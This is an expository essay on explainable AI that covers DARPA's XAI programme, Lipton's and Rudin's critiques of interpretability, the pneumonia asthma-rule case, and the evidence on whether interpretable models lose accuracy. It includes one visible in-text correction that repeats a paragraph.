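# What explainable AI means and what explanations are for: Gunning's DARPA programme and Lipton's critique of interpretability

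## Learned models and why people ask them for explanations

Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is the branch of AI research that tries to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. Most of it concerns systems that learn their behaviour from data. No programmer wrote the steps these systems take from input to output, and often no programmer can retrace them. Two documents did much to shape how researchers talk about this problem. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016) is a call for research proposals from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. David Gunning managed the programme. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) is a short critical paper in which Zachary Lipton, then a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, San Diego, asked what his colleagues meant when they called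 a model interpretable.

Gunning and Lipton both wrote for readers who already knew how a computer learns a model from data and how researchers evaluate it.

### Fitting a model to data

A learned model is a function from input variables, called features, to outputs. Its parameters, the numbers inside it, are learned from data rather than set by a programmer. Writers on explanation still use the example of a 1990s project in which researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University wanted to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) used the records of 14,199 adults treated at 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. For each patient they had the outcome and 46 features,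 such as age, temperature, blood pressure and whether the patient had asthma. About 11% of the patients had died.

They compared eight methods. The simplest to describe is logistic regression, a linear model. It gives every feature a weight, multiplies each feature's value by its weight, and adds up the results:

score = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ

The x's are the features and the β's are the parameters. A fixed formula, p = 1/(1 + e^(−score)), turns the score into a probability of death. A score of 0 gives 50%, and a score of about −2.2 gives 10%. A reader can look up the weight for asthma to see how it affects the prediction, since a positive weight raises the predicted risk and a negative one lowers it.

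A decision tree reaches a prediction through a series of questions, such as whether the patient's systolic blood pressure is below 60 or whether the patient is over 80. Each answer leads down a branch to another question, until the branch ends in a prediction. The parameters are the choice of questions and the cut-off values. Anyone can follow a branch from top to bottom and write it down as an if-then rule, and the Pittsburgh project also had a program that produced such rules directly. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (1995), by Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, gives two examples. A patient younger than 23 whose blood oxygen pressure is above 47.5 is at low risk, and a patient whose systolic pressure is below 60 is at high risk.

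A neural network consists of many small units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the sum through a smooth curve, and the results feed further units. The network of Cooper and colleagues had 63 inputs (17 of the features went in twice, once as measured and once sorted into ranges), eight intermediate or "hidden" units, and one output, with roughly 600 weights in all. Even in this network, which is tiny by present standards, asthma no longer has one weight that a doctor could look up. It has a separate connection to each hidden unit, and what those connections do to the prediction depends on the values of the other inputs. A black box is a model whose outputs people can observe but whose workings they cannot follow. Cooper and colleagues praised neural networks as an effective "black-box" procedure, but in the same paragraph they called this a weakness, since it is hard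 to inspect a trained network to see what it has learned, or to add medical knowledge that the data lack.

To train a network, the computer compares the network's predictions with the known outcomes and adjusts the weights to reduce the training objective, a single number that measures the error. It then repeats this, which in the Pittsburgh case took 20,000 passes over the data and about a day of computing. A model can do well on its training cases just by fitting chance patterns in them, so the researchers trained on 9,847 patients and tested on the other 4,352. Test accuracy is the share of these unseen cases that the model gets right.

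Ambrosino and colleagues found that accuracy is a crude measure. When their program treated all errors as equally bad, it produced rules that were 89.9% accurate on test patients but put 422 of the 451 who died in the low-risk group. The doctors wanted a death rate of about 1% among patients classified as low-risk. So the researchers set the program to count classifying a patient who died as low-risk as 30 times worse than the opposite error. The new rules met the doctors' standard, and accuracy fell to 44.6%. Changing the score fixed this mismatch between the score and the rules' purpose, but the project had another mismatch that had no fix.

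### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes a project from two decades earlier for which Rich Caruana had trained neural networks. A rule-learning program trained on similar data produced the unexpected rule that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

Doctors regard asthma as a serious danger for someone with pneumonia, but the rule described the records correctly. Hospitals usually sent such patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that people with asthma probably watch their breathing and seek help sooner. He reports the whole explanation as what the project's doctors thought probable, whereas the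 2015 paper states it as fact. Neither Ambrosino and colleagues nor Cooper and colleagues mention the rule, so the case depends on Caruana's later accounts.

Testing did not expose the problem because the test patients were a random sample from the same hospitals. Those with asthma had also gone to intensive care, and most of them had lived. A model that gave them a low risk was therefore right about them, and its score went up. In his 2022 slides, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana makes the point that the test set rewards a model for such predictions. More test data of the same kind would have confirmed the pattern.

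The models estimated a patient's risk of dying given the care that hospitals provided, but a doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs to know that person's risk of dying at home. Cooper and colleagues acknowledged this difference. They assumed that a patient with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home, and they explained that the ideal test, a trial that sent patients home at random, would be unethical. The assumption looks false for patients with asthma. The researchers already knew that their data might mislead them in general, and they learned from the rule that it did so for this particular group.

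If the project had used an uncorrected model for triage (sorting patients by urgency), the model would have rated people with asthma as low-risk and so recommended treating them at home. They would then have missed the care that had made their risk look low.

This never happened, because the researchers decided against using the neural networks on patients and chose logistic regression. That model had learned the same pattern, but they could see it as a negative weight on asthma, and they could set the weight to zero or make it positive. They could have dealt with asthma in a network too, for instance by retraining it without the asthmatic patients. According to Caruana and colleagues, they decided against the network because they worried about what other patterns it might have learned. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also have received unusually aggressive treatment, and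 the network might have rated them as safe to send home too. Nobody looked inside the network to find out, so even its having learned the asthma pattern is an inference, though a fairly safe one, since simpler methods had learned it.

The accuracy the researchers gave up by choosing logistic regression over the neural network depended on the dataset. The usual measure here is the AUC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. On one of the project's datasets the gap was large, with the neural network reaching 0.86 and logistic regression only 0.77. On the 14,199 patients described above the gap was about 0.02, and Cooper and colleagues found that the error rates of all eight methods lay within one percentage point of each other. On this second dataset, at least,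 the safe model was nearly as accurate, although the case is often described as a choice between an accurate model and a safe one.

Caruana and colleagues went back to those 14,199 patients with a newer method, which they call a GA2M, a generalized additive model with pairwise interactions. It keeps the sum of logistic regression but replaces each weight with a curve:

score = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

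Each fⱼ is a graph that shows how one feature raises or lowers the risk across the feature's whole range. Each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of features, and a reader can view it as a heat map. The pneumonia model had 46 graphs of single features and 10 of pairs. Its AUC was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, a method that combines many decision trees. The asthma graph again showed a lower risk, and an expert could delete or redraw it without changing the other graphs.

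The new model also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease and for those with a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause, earlier and more aggressive care. The 1990s researchers had not noticed either pattern. This supports the decision to hold the neural network back, but it casts some doubt on the idea that readable rules had kept the project safe, since the rules had revealed only one of at least three misleading patterns in the data.

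The graphs help catch a mistake only if somebody recognises it. The asthma rule was easy to question, even with little medical training. The age graph was harder to interpret because it showed small jumps in risk at 67 and 86 that Caruana and colleagues could only guess at the reasons for. They suggested retirement and a change of insurance for the first and different treatment of the very old for the second, but the jumps may also have been artefacts of the model. They warn readers against taking the graphs as statements about causes. They also demonstrated the graphs on a model they had built themselves, and did not test whether hospital doctors would spot the same problems.

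Caruana points out that an insurer forecasting deaths under existing care should keep the asthma pattern, because it improves the forecast. The pattern becomes dangerous when the forecast is used to decide who gets that care. The 2015 paper lists deleting the asthma feature among the possible repairs, but by 2017 Caruana thought this would not solve the problem and preferred to keep the feature in a model that people can read and edit. He does not explain why, but one likely reason is that other features, such as wheezing, would carry much of the same information.

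### Programs that could print their reasoning

People had hoped to check programs by reading their rules well before the Pittsburgh project began. Bruce Buchanan, a co-author of the 1995 rule-learning paper, had helped to design MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s that advised doctors on infections and antibiotics. MYCIN was an expert system whose builders wrote its rules by hand after talking to specialists. When a user asked how it had reached a conclusion, it could print the rules it had applied. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, a chapter in a 1984 book on MYCIN, Scott, Clancey and colleagues thought that both experts and laypeople would more readily accept a program that could explain its actions.

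A printed trace of this kind shows exactly what the program did, but it still disappointed people. William Clancey tried to turn MYCIN into a tutor for medical students, and he wrote in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1981) that he had not expected its explanations to help students so little.

*Correction: the last sentence of the paragraph above came out garbled. This paragraph replaces it.*

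A printed trace of this kind shows exactly what the program did, but it still disappointed people. William Clancey tried to turn MYCIN into a tutor for medical students, and in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* he recalled his surprise at how little its explanations could help them. He wrote that his team had never decided what they expected an explanation to convey.

MYCIN's "tetracycline rule" had puzzled Clancey since he joined the project. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls an essay he wrote in 1975 on why it was so hard to understand. The rule kept MYCIN from recommending tetracycline, an antibiotic, for young children, because the drug can permanently stain teeth that are still forming. MYCIN could apply the rule without that fact, so the fact was not in the program and no trace could print it. Clancey concluded that such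 rules rest on deeper medical knowledge, and that only this knowledge can justify them. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) pointed out that a program also has to fit its explanations to the person who asks, because users differ in expertise.

Later researchers tried to build the missing knowledge into their systems. Swartout, Paris and Moore wrote about "explainable expert systems" in 1991, and Van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso described an "explainable artificial intelligence" system for a military training game in 2004. DARPA cites both papers, so the phrase is older than DARPA's programme, though it is unclear who used it first. Clancey later joined the programme, in a group that worked on psychological models of explanation.

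By then, learned models had replaced most hand-written rules. According to DARPA, this happened because the rules cost too much to build and broke down too easily in real conditions, while learned models worked better. One could print a trace of a neural network too, but for the pneumonia network it would be a list of several hundred multiplications and sums, and almost none of the intermediate numbers would mean anything to a doctor.

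### The year 2016

By 2016 deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, had produced the most accurate models for many tasks, and institutions were beginning to use learned models in medicine, lending and the courts. In April 2016 the European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation, which some scholars read as giving people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. The regulation has applied since May 2018. Lipton presented his paper in June 2016 at a workshop on human interpretability in machine learning in New York. The paper cites both the new law and the pneumonia case. On 10 August DARPA published its call, with Gunning as the technical contact. DARPA asked for proposals by 1 November and planned four years of work from May 2017.

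## Gunning's definition of explainable AI

The goal of Gunning's programme concerned people more than models. In its 2016 call, DARPA asked for machine-learning techniques that would let end users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. An end user here is someone who depends on a system's decisions, recommendations or actions to do a job, and so needs to know the reasons for them.

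In 2019, about halfway through the programme, Gunning and Aha turned its goal into a definition in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*. They define an AI system as explainable if it can explain its rationale to its users, show them its strengths and weaknesses, and give them an idea of what it will do in future. The call had already listed these abilities and added that the system should "perhaps" also show users how to correct its mistakes. The 2019 definition leaves out this fourth ability, which DARPA doubted most techniques of the time could provide and which Gunning's slides for prospective bidders mark as "Extra Credit".

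Gunning and Aha also say why they preferred "explainable" to "interpretable", "comprehensible" or "transparent". They wanted to make systems understandable to people through effective explanations, and to draw on what psychologists and other social scientists know about explanation. They add that the old rule-based programs had disappointed users partly because a summary of a program's inner workings is not a sufficient explanation. Clancey had learned the same from MYCIN. This lesson probably helps explain their choice of word, since "explainable" directs attention to the person who has to make sense of the system, while "transparent" directs it to the workings.

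### Six questions from a user

Gunning presented his slides the day after DARPA published the call. One slide shows a user with six questions in front of an opaque system, then the same user, who can now answer them, in front of an explainable system. DARPA did not specify what an answer to each question must contain, and the six questions need quite different answers.

A user who asks "Why did you do that?" wants to know the grounds for a single output. A good answer gives only the few features of the case that most influenced the decision, because nobody could read the whole calculation. A user who asks "Why not something else?" has an alternative in mind, so the answer has to identify what led the model to its actual output rather than that alternative. For example, a high temperature may be part of the reason a model predicts pneumonia, but it does not explain why the model did not predict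 influenza instead.

The questions "When do you succeed?" and "When do you fail?" concern a whole range of cases, so an explanation of one decision cannot answer them, however detailed it is. The user needs something like a breakdown of the system's record by type of case, with a warning about types that were missing from the training data. Although the questions are addressed to the machine, a test team could provide the answers on a printed card.

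To answer "When can I trust you?", the user has to apply that record to the current case before the outcome is known. The answer depends on the stakes as well as on the system, since an error rate of one in twenty may be fine for sorting a reading list but intolerable for choosing a target. For the last question, "How do I correct an error?", the user needs to know which part of the data or the model produced the error, and what change would remove it without spoiling other outputs. Caruana's editable asthma graph provided both, but the matching line on Gunning's slide, "I know why you erred", covers only the cause of the error.

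DARPA had two kinds of user in mind, and the questions mean different things to each. One is an intelligence analyst, for whom an algorithm searches a mass of video, images and text and recommends activity to investigate. The slides give a sample output, two trucks performing a loading activity. She has to decide whether to spend more time on the item, report it as evidence, or discard it as a false alarm. If she asks why the system flagged this clip, a useful answer would be the frames in which crates pass from one truck to the other. If she asks why the system did not classify the scene as a breakdown, the answer has to mention something that a breakdown would lack. The crates meet that requirement too, but the mere presence of two stationary trucks does not.

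To judge where the system succeeds and fails, the analyst needs its record on similar clips, such as how many of its loading alerts from night footage were wrong. DARPA warned that such models also drift, becoming less accurate as conditions change from those in their training data, and that the analyst has to notice when this happens. Her judgement of when to trust the system may therefore be wrong a few months later. To correct an error, she might only need to mark an alert as false so that the developers can retrain the model.

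The other user is an operator. In the call, he tests a new autonomous system and decides how to use it in future missions. In the 2019 article, he sends an autonomous vehicle along a route. Such a vehicle learns by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, usually in a simulation, and adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) to collect more reward. The operator reads the explanation after the mission (in an "after-action review" in the slides) and then decides which tasks to delegate next.

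Suppose the vehicle left the road and crossed a field. The reason lies partly in the future, because the detour makes sense only given the delay that staying on the road would have caused. Explaining why the vehicle did not wait therefore requires comparing the detour with waiting, a course of action it never took. DARPA wanted explanations of decisions like this one and had little interest in explanations of steering and braking. It also expected operating conditions to differ from the design specifications and expected missions that nobody had planned for, so the vehicle's past record is a limited guide to when it will succeed or fail. The operator needs some idea of how the policy would respond to a flooded field that never came up in the simulation. He has to decide whether he trusts the vehicle enough to send it out tomorrow. He probably cannot retrain the policy, so correcting an error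 may mean forbidding a certain kind of route and reporting the failure.

The analyst can watch the video before she acts on a recommendation, but the operator commits himself before he sees the result. Reasons for single outputs will therefore help her a good deal, whereas he depends more on a sound mental model of how the system works and what it will do. An explanation written for one of them could be of little use to the other, even if both systems used the same kind of network.

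### Three problems and three technical strategies

DARPA divided the work into three research challenges: how to produce more explainable models, how to design the interface that presents the explanations, and how to understand what makes an explanation effective for people. In its call for proposals, DARPA required each development team to work on the model and the interface together, because it thought breakthroughs were more likely to come from the right combination of the two. Gunning told bidders to expect 8 to 12 such teams, each funded at $800,000 to $2 million a year, and DARPA eventually chose 11.

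DARPA wanted the interface to be well designed and also to let the user hold a dialogue with the system and explore an explanation in more detail. The call's example is a 2015 prototype by Kulesza and colleagues, who set out principles of explanation, built an interface from them, and tested whether its explanations worked. DARPA called the example basic because the model behind the interface was a naive Bayes classifier, a simple method that sorts texts by adding up the evidence from each word.

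DARPA asked a separate team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, to summarise existing psychological theories of explanation and then build a computational model that could predict how effective a given explanation would be. The programme's managers conceded in 2021 that this model had been too ambitious. The team instead produced descriptive models, which set out the steps by which an explanation might change what a user knows and does.

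DARPA named three strategies for the models themselves and said that bidders could combine them or propose something else. "Deep explanation" means changing a deep network, or adding to it, so that it produces explanations along with its outputs. A team led by the defence contractor Raytheon BBN built a system of this kind to answer questions about images. The researchers matched individual units inside the network to concepts such as wheels and handlebars. When the network classifies a picture, the system looks up which labelled units were active and turns their labels into a sentence such as "this object is a bicycle because it has two wheels and handlebars".

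The "interpretable models" strategy is to learn a model whose structure people can follow from the start. DARPA's leading example was the Bayesian rule list, which Letham, Rudin and colleagues had used in 2015 to predict strokes. A Bayesian rule list is an ordered list of if-then rules, each with a probability attached. The reader goes down the list until a rule fits the patient and reads off the risk. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin later became the best-known critic of the premise behind DARPA's programme.

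"Model induction" treats the original model as a black box and leaves it unchanged. The call's example is a method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016. Applied to the pneumonia network, it would make many slightly altered copies of one patient's record, run the network on each copy, and fit a small linear model to the results. The small model's weights indicate which features mattered for similar patients. The method works on almost any learned model, which is why DARPA wanted it in the portfolio.

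These strategies differ greatly in how closely they tie the explanation to the computation. A rule list is its own explanation. The sentence about the bicycle describes something that happened inside the network, but it omits how the active units combined to give the answer, and someone may have labelled a unit wrongly. Model induction uses only the network's inputs and outputs, so the small linear model can match the network's behaviour near one patient without sharing any of its steps. The call treats all three as routes to the same goal because of how DARPA defined that goal.

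### Judging an explanation by its effect

Gunning and Aha argue that an explanation's effectiveness depends on how it helps its users, which only experiments with people can show. They therefore rule out measuring a model's explainability automatically, though they note that this would be convenient. Explainability in this sense is a relation between a system, an explanation and a user. The same network with the same accompanying text might be explainable to an analyst with ten years' experience but not to a new recruit.

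This has the clear advantage that a claim to have built an explainable system can be tested. Lipton complained that researchers declared their models interpretable without arguing for the claim. He asked those who offered explanations after the fact to set a clear objective and produce evidence that the explanation achieves it. DARPA required its teams to do roughly this.

DARPA did not always use "explainable" in the relational sense, however. The call also ranks techniques by explainability, with decision trees near the top and deep learning at the bottom, and describes some as "inherently more explainable". These rankings don't depend on any user, task or interface. Here "explainable" seems to mean something like "simple in structure", a property a model has whether or not anyone looks at it. Simple structure may well help users, but under the relational definition, that is a hypothesis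 the programme was supposed to test.

An explanation that is false but still helps is a harder test for the definition. Suppose the analyst's video classifier detects loading mainly from the time stamp, because most of the loading in its training footage happened at dawn. A separate text generator, trained to produce text that analysts like, outputs the explanation that crates are moving between the trucks. The analyst looks for crates and discards the false alarms, which show none. Her decisions improve and she rates the explanation as clear and useful, even though it is wrong about how the classifier detects loading.

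The call allows this arrangement, although one could object that, on the wording of the 2019 definition, the system has not explained *its* rationale. Under model induction, the call suggests using story generation to "rationalize" plausible explanations of a system's reasoning, but it does not specify how anyone would check that the story was true. Two months before the call, Lipton had warned that explanations tuned to satisfy people's subjective demands could be misleading but plausible.

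DARPA's evaluation framework gives some protection because it tests whether users can predict what the system will do, in addition to measuring ratings and task performance. An analyst who believes the explanation about the crates will expect the system to flag a loading at noon, and it will not. The prediction test would expose the false explanation if the evaluators had included footage from noon. If all the test footage came from the same source as the training footage, the false explanation and the true one would lead to the same predictions, and nobody would notice the error. The pneumonia project had the same problem.

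How much the falsehood matters depends on which of the six questions the user is asking. An analyst who checks every alert by eye loses little by being wrong about the time stamp. It would matter far more to somebody deciding whether the system will work in a region where people load trucks in the afternoon. An engineer who trusted the false explanation would try to fix how the system recognises crates and leave the actual fault in place. An explanation will therefore usually have to be true to meet the whole definition, including the parts on weaknesses and future behaviour, but it can succeed without being true if an evaluator measures only whether decisions on a fixed set of cases improve.

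The reverse case is an explanation that is accurate but useless to most readers, such as a printed trace of the pneumonia network. By DARPA's standard, the trace explains nothing to a doctor, which seems right for a programme about end users. A researcher with a week and the right software might still be able to use it, so it would count as an explanation for the researcher. DARPA's programme did not cover that use. It concentrated on explaining models to end users and left aside the engineers who build a system and the people it makes decisions about.

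Judging explanations by their effect is also awkward because a true, well-written explanation can change nothing if the user is in a hurry or was already deciding as well as anyone could. An evaluator who measures no effect can't tell from that result alone whether the explanation or the situation was the cause. This is one reason DARPA planned to measure several things at once.

### Does understanding cost accuracy?

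DARPA's call justifies funding a range of strategies instead of the most promising one by citing an inherent tension between predictive accuracy and explainability. It states that the most accurate methods, such as deep learning, are often the least explainable, and the most explainable, such as decision trees, are less accurate. The programme would supply techniques at many points between these extremes, so that future developers could pick the point that suited their application. By 2019 Gunning and Aha were writing more cautiously that there "seems to be" such a tension.

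Gunning illustrated the premise in his slides for bidders with a graph that plots accuracy against explainability. Families of techniques are scattered between deep learning at one extreme and decision trees at the other. The explainability axis is labelled "Explainability (notional)", and Gunning and Aha also called the graph notional when they reprinted it. It was not based on measurements, and it is hard to see how it could have been, since under DARPA's own definition the explainability of a family of techniques depends on the particular users and tasks.

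There is a sense in which the premise is trivially true. Let F be all the models that a computer could fit to some data, and let S be those among them that are simple enough for people to follow. Since S is part of F,

lowest training error in S ≥ lowest training error in F

Restricting a model can never improve its best possible fit to the training data, but it may worsen that fit a lot, a little or not at all. On new cases, a restricted model can do better, because a flexible one has more opportunity to fit chance patterns. In the pneumonia research, the neural network performed much better on one dataset, while Caruana's readable model was competitive on another.

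Lipton took seriously the possibility that transparency might reduce predictive power, and he worried that people would accept the loss too readily. Some arguments against black boxes, he wrote, seem to rule out any model that could match or surpass human abilities on complex tasks. Researchers might build transparent models to win doctors' trust, and so hold back the longer-term aim of improving health care. He argued that anyone who gives up predictive power should make sure that the wish for transparency is justified and isn't merely a concession to institutional bias against new methods. He also pointed out that researchers can explain an opaque model after the fact without losing accuracy, which is the attraction of model induction. Accuracy and explainability therefore conflict only when someone wants the model itself to be understandable.

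Rudin wants that, at least where the stakes are high, and she denies that it usually means losing accuracy. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must conflict. She usually uses "interpretable" for a model whose form is restricted so that it is useful to someone or is consistent with what is known about the field. She argues separately that explanations added to a black box afterwards cannot be fully true to it.

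She reproduces DARPA's graph, which she attributes to the call, and objects that it isn't based on data and its axes have no units. She also finds it unclear what experiment could produce such a graph. She asks whether it would be fair to compare a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 and conclude that interpretable models are inaccurate. Her objection is correct but somewhat irrelevant to the graph, because Gunning had never claimed to be plotting data. It is a stronger objection to the premise that accuracy and interpretability are in tension. DARPA offered no evidence for that tension in the call, and it expected that interpretable models might perform below the optimum.

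Rudin's best-known evidence comes from criminal justice. COMPAS is a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It draws on more than 130 factors, and its owner keeps the formula secret. Rudin compares it with a model that a program called CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida. The complete CORELS model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three priors, and no arrest for everybody else. On the Broward County data, the two models have similar rates of true and false positives and true and false negatives.

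CORELS finds such a list by minimising

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ set to 0.01, the program adds a rule only if the rule cuts the training error by at least one percentage point. Rudin's own method can therefore give up some training accuracy to keep the model simple. She claims that this loss is negligible on most real problems, though she does not deny that it can occur on the training data.

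The comparison with COMPAS is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin says that, judging by its documentation, people could interpret it if its owner published it. The comparison therefore shows that courts gained no accuracy from a long, secret questionnaire, but it doesn't compare a simple model with a complex learned one. Better evidence comes from two earlier studies that Rudin cites, one of them partly her own, in which ordinary and interpretable machine-learning methods predicted recidivism about equally well for many types of crime and several definitions of reoffending. Even this result may only mean that the available records contain little information beyond age and criminal history for a more flexible model to use.

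A long questionnaire can also be less accurate in use than in a test on clean data, because clerks can make mistakes when filling it in. If they make a mistake in 1% of entries, the chance that a form with 130 entries contains no mistake is about 27% (0.99 to the power of 130). Rudin reports that typing errors in COMPAS forms seem to be common and have sometimes affected bail decisions.

Her second main example is credit. In 2018 FICO, the American credit-scoring company, asked competition entrants to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*, describe how a team that included Rudin built a two-layer additive model instead of a black box, designing it to resemble the scoring sheets with subscales that people already used. According to Rudin, the interpretable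 and black-box models performed equally well on these data, and the team won a prize.

Chen and colleagues also explain why it worked. The dataset had 23 features, each already meaningful to a person, and about as many good borrowers as bad ones. They write that most algorithms perform almost equally well on data of this kind, because the algorithm does not need to construct its own representation. Rudin likewise says her claim holds particularly for structured data with meaningful features. A single pixel in a photograph means nothing, and deep networks do better on images because they build edges, shapes and objects out of pixels. We can therefore learn little from credit and recidivism records about DARPA's two test areas, which were the analysis of multimedia data, including video, and the control of autonomous vehicles by reinforcement learning.

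Rudin tries to extend the claim to images. She describes a network to which its developers added a layer of prototypes, which are characteristic parts of training images, such as the head or throat feathers of a particular bird species. The network classifies a new picture by adding up how closely its parts resemble the prototypes, so a user can see which comparisons led to "clay-colored sparrow". She reports that it is about as accurate as the networks the developers started from. This is promising, though it rests on a small number of networks by her own collaborators. DARPA's definition would require someone to test whether seeing the comparisons helps bird-watchers understand the system better.

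She offers a theoretical argument too. The Rashomon set of a dataset, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event, contains every model whose accuracy is close to the best available:

Rashomon set = all models f with error(f) ≤ lowest error + ε

Here ε is the small loss of accuracy one is willing to accept. Finite data often cannot decide between many good models. For example, random forests, neural networks and other very different methods can score about the same. Rudin argues that if the set is large and its members differ widely, it probably includes some that a simpler function could approximate well, and hence some that people can interpret. She offers this as a conjecture ("I suspect this happens often") and adds that such models may be hard to find. Her argument is a reason to look for an accurate simple model, but it does not guarantee that one exists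 for a particular problem. It is weakest where one family of methods is far more accurate than the others, as deep learning is in vision.

Rudin argues that understandable models can end up more accurate, because their users find mistakes in the data. She worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid from repair tickets, inspection reports and cable records, some from the 1890s. The algorithms differed by at most 1% on any fixed version of the data. The researchers made much larger gains when they read the models, noticed errors and false assumptions, and reprocessed the data. A benchmark that holds the data fixed would not measure these gains.

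She concedes that interpretable models take more computation and expert knowledge to build, and that some high-stakes task might really need a black box, though she had not come across one. She proposes banning black boxes for certain decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Her milder proposal would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how well interpretable methods do on the same task. This should appeal even to people who believe in the trade-off, since the results would show how large it is.

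Others had reached similar findings earlier, and the usual reference is *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, a 2006 paper by the statistician David Hand. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) reports Hand's result that simple models often achieved more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a standard collection of public datasets. It advises starting with a simple model and moving to a complex one only after measuring the difference. The lost predictive power may matter very little in an advertising system, but in a hospital it could mean missed diagnoses.

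Some comparisons do find that readable models are less accurate. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison by Johansson and colleagues on 16 classification tasks from drug research. Single decision trees and rule lists were less accurate than opaque models that combined many simpler ones, but the difference was limited, which suggests a real but mild trade-off.

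*Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) summarises two studies that responded to Rudin and tested whether the models Rudin calls interpretable are easier for people to understand. In user studies by Herm and colleagues, participants regarded a highly accurate neural network as explainable when it came with SHAP explanations, which assign each feature a share of the credit for a prediction. These findings were preliminary, and they measured only how explainable people thought the network was, so a fluent but false explanation could earn the same rating. Bell and colleagues looked at two areas of public policy and found that interpretable models were not necessarily more explainable than black boxes, and that there was no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability. They still thought it important to build in explainability from the start where the stakes are high.

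If Bell and colleagues are right, their result casts doubt on the assumption, made by Rudin and reflected in DARPA's graph, that a restricted form makes a model easier to understand. But the result is roughly what one would expect from DARPA's definition. Under that definition, explainability depends on the user and the explanation, so the type of model alone does not determine it.

Some reviewers suggest that the disagreement is mostly about different kinds of data. The survey *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) accepts Rudin's point for structured data with meaningful features, but expects a trade-off where the function is complex and there are enough data to learn it. *Transparent AI* (2025) likewise expects larger gaps for high-dimensional data and subtle patterns. Neither work measures the gap, but the suggestion fits the evidence on both sides better than a general rule for or against a trade-off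 would.

Recent comparisons have mostly stayed with tabular data, where Rudin's case was already strongest. *XNNTab* (2025) presents a neural network for such data with a sparse autoencoder, an added component that re-expresses the network's internal values so that only a few are active at once and people can more easily attach a meaning to each. The network was more accurate than other interpretable models on nearly all the datasets its developers tried. On one dataset it was slightly less accurate than random forests and XGBoost, which both combine many decision trees. The developers conclude that interpretability reduces accuracy very little, but they were testing their own method, and for some rival methods they relied on published figures from differently designed tests. Their results also suggest that, on most of these datasets, the older interpretable models were less accurate than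 an interpretable model can be.

Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger study, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, which tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets, with more than 700,000 training runs. They did not include black boxes, so their results cannot settle whether interpretable models are less accurate, although they cite a study by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. They did find that methods that search for the sparsest possible model take significantly longer to train, which they call an interpretability tax. This supports Rudin's concession about computation.

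Billa and colleagues also tried to predict from a dataset's properties which interpretable method would do best on it. They succeeded when the output was a number, and descendants of Caruana's readable pneumonia model were among the best performers. When the output was a category, as in recidivism or loan default, they found no stable ranking, and the dataset's properties were no useful guide. So for the kind of decisions Rudin cares about, a developer who tries one interpretable method and finds it inaccurate has learned little about the others. The study measured interpretability only by proxies such as tree size, and no users took part.

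DARPA's view had changed by the time the programme ended in 2021. Its managers said that the programme, in line with the research of the time, had assumed a tension between performance and explainability, and they reported evidence that explainability can improve performance. They explained that training a system to produce explanations as well as predictions gives it extra guidance, because it has to reduce its errors on both, and that this can push it towards a better internal representation of its subject. They did not expect this to hold in every case, and said that much work remained to find out when it does. The finding gives only limited support to Rudin, who argues for models simple enough to need no separate explanation, because a deep network that has become more accurate by learning to produce explanations may still be as hard to follow inside as it was before.

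## Understanding as the goal, and the DARPA programme's user studies

Under DARPA's definition, an explanation works if it gives the user a better idea of what a system does and will do. Psychologists call this idea a mental model, a person's picture of how something works. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) says that a good mental model lets people understand a system's behaviour, and a very good one lets them predict it. A mental model doesn't have to resemble the system's internal workings. An operator who expects his vehicle to leave the road whenever traffic slows may have a good mental model of it without knowing anything about neural networks.

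### How to test a mental model

Researchers cannot observe a mental model, so they infer it from what a person says and does. They might show the operator a new map and ask which way the vehicle will go, which kinds of route it will handle badly, or what he would have to change to keep it off the fields. DARPA's evaluation plan included all three tests: predicting the system's next action, judging its strengths and weaknesses, and predicting the effect of intervening. Someone can pass one test and fail another. After watching fifty missions, the operator may predict the next one out of habit without knowing how to change the vehicle's behaviour.

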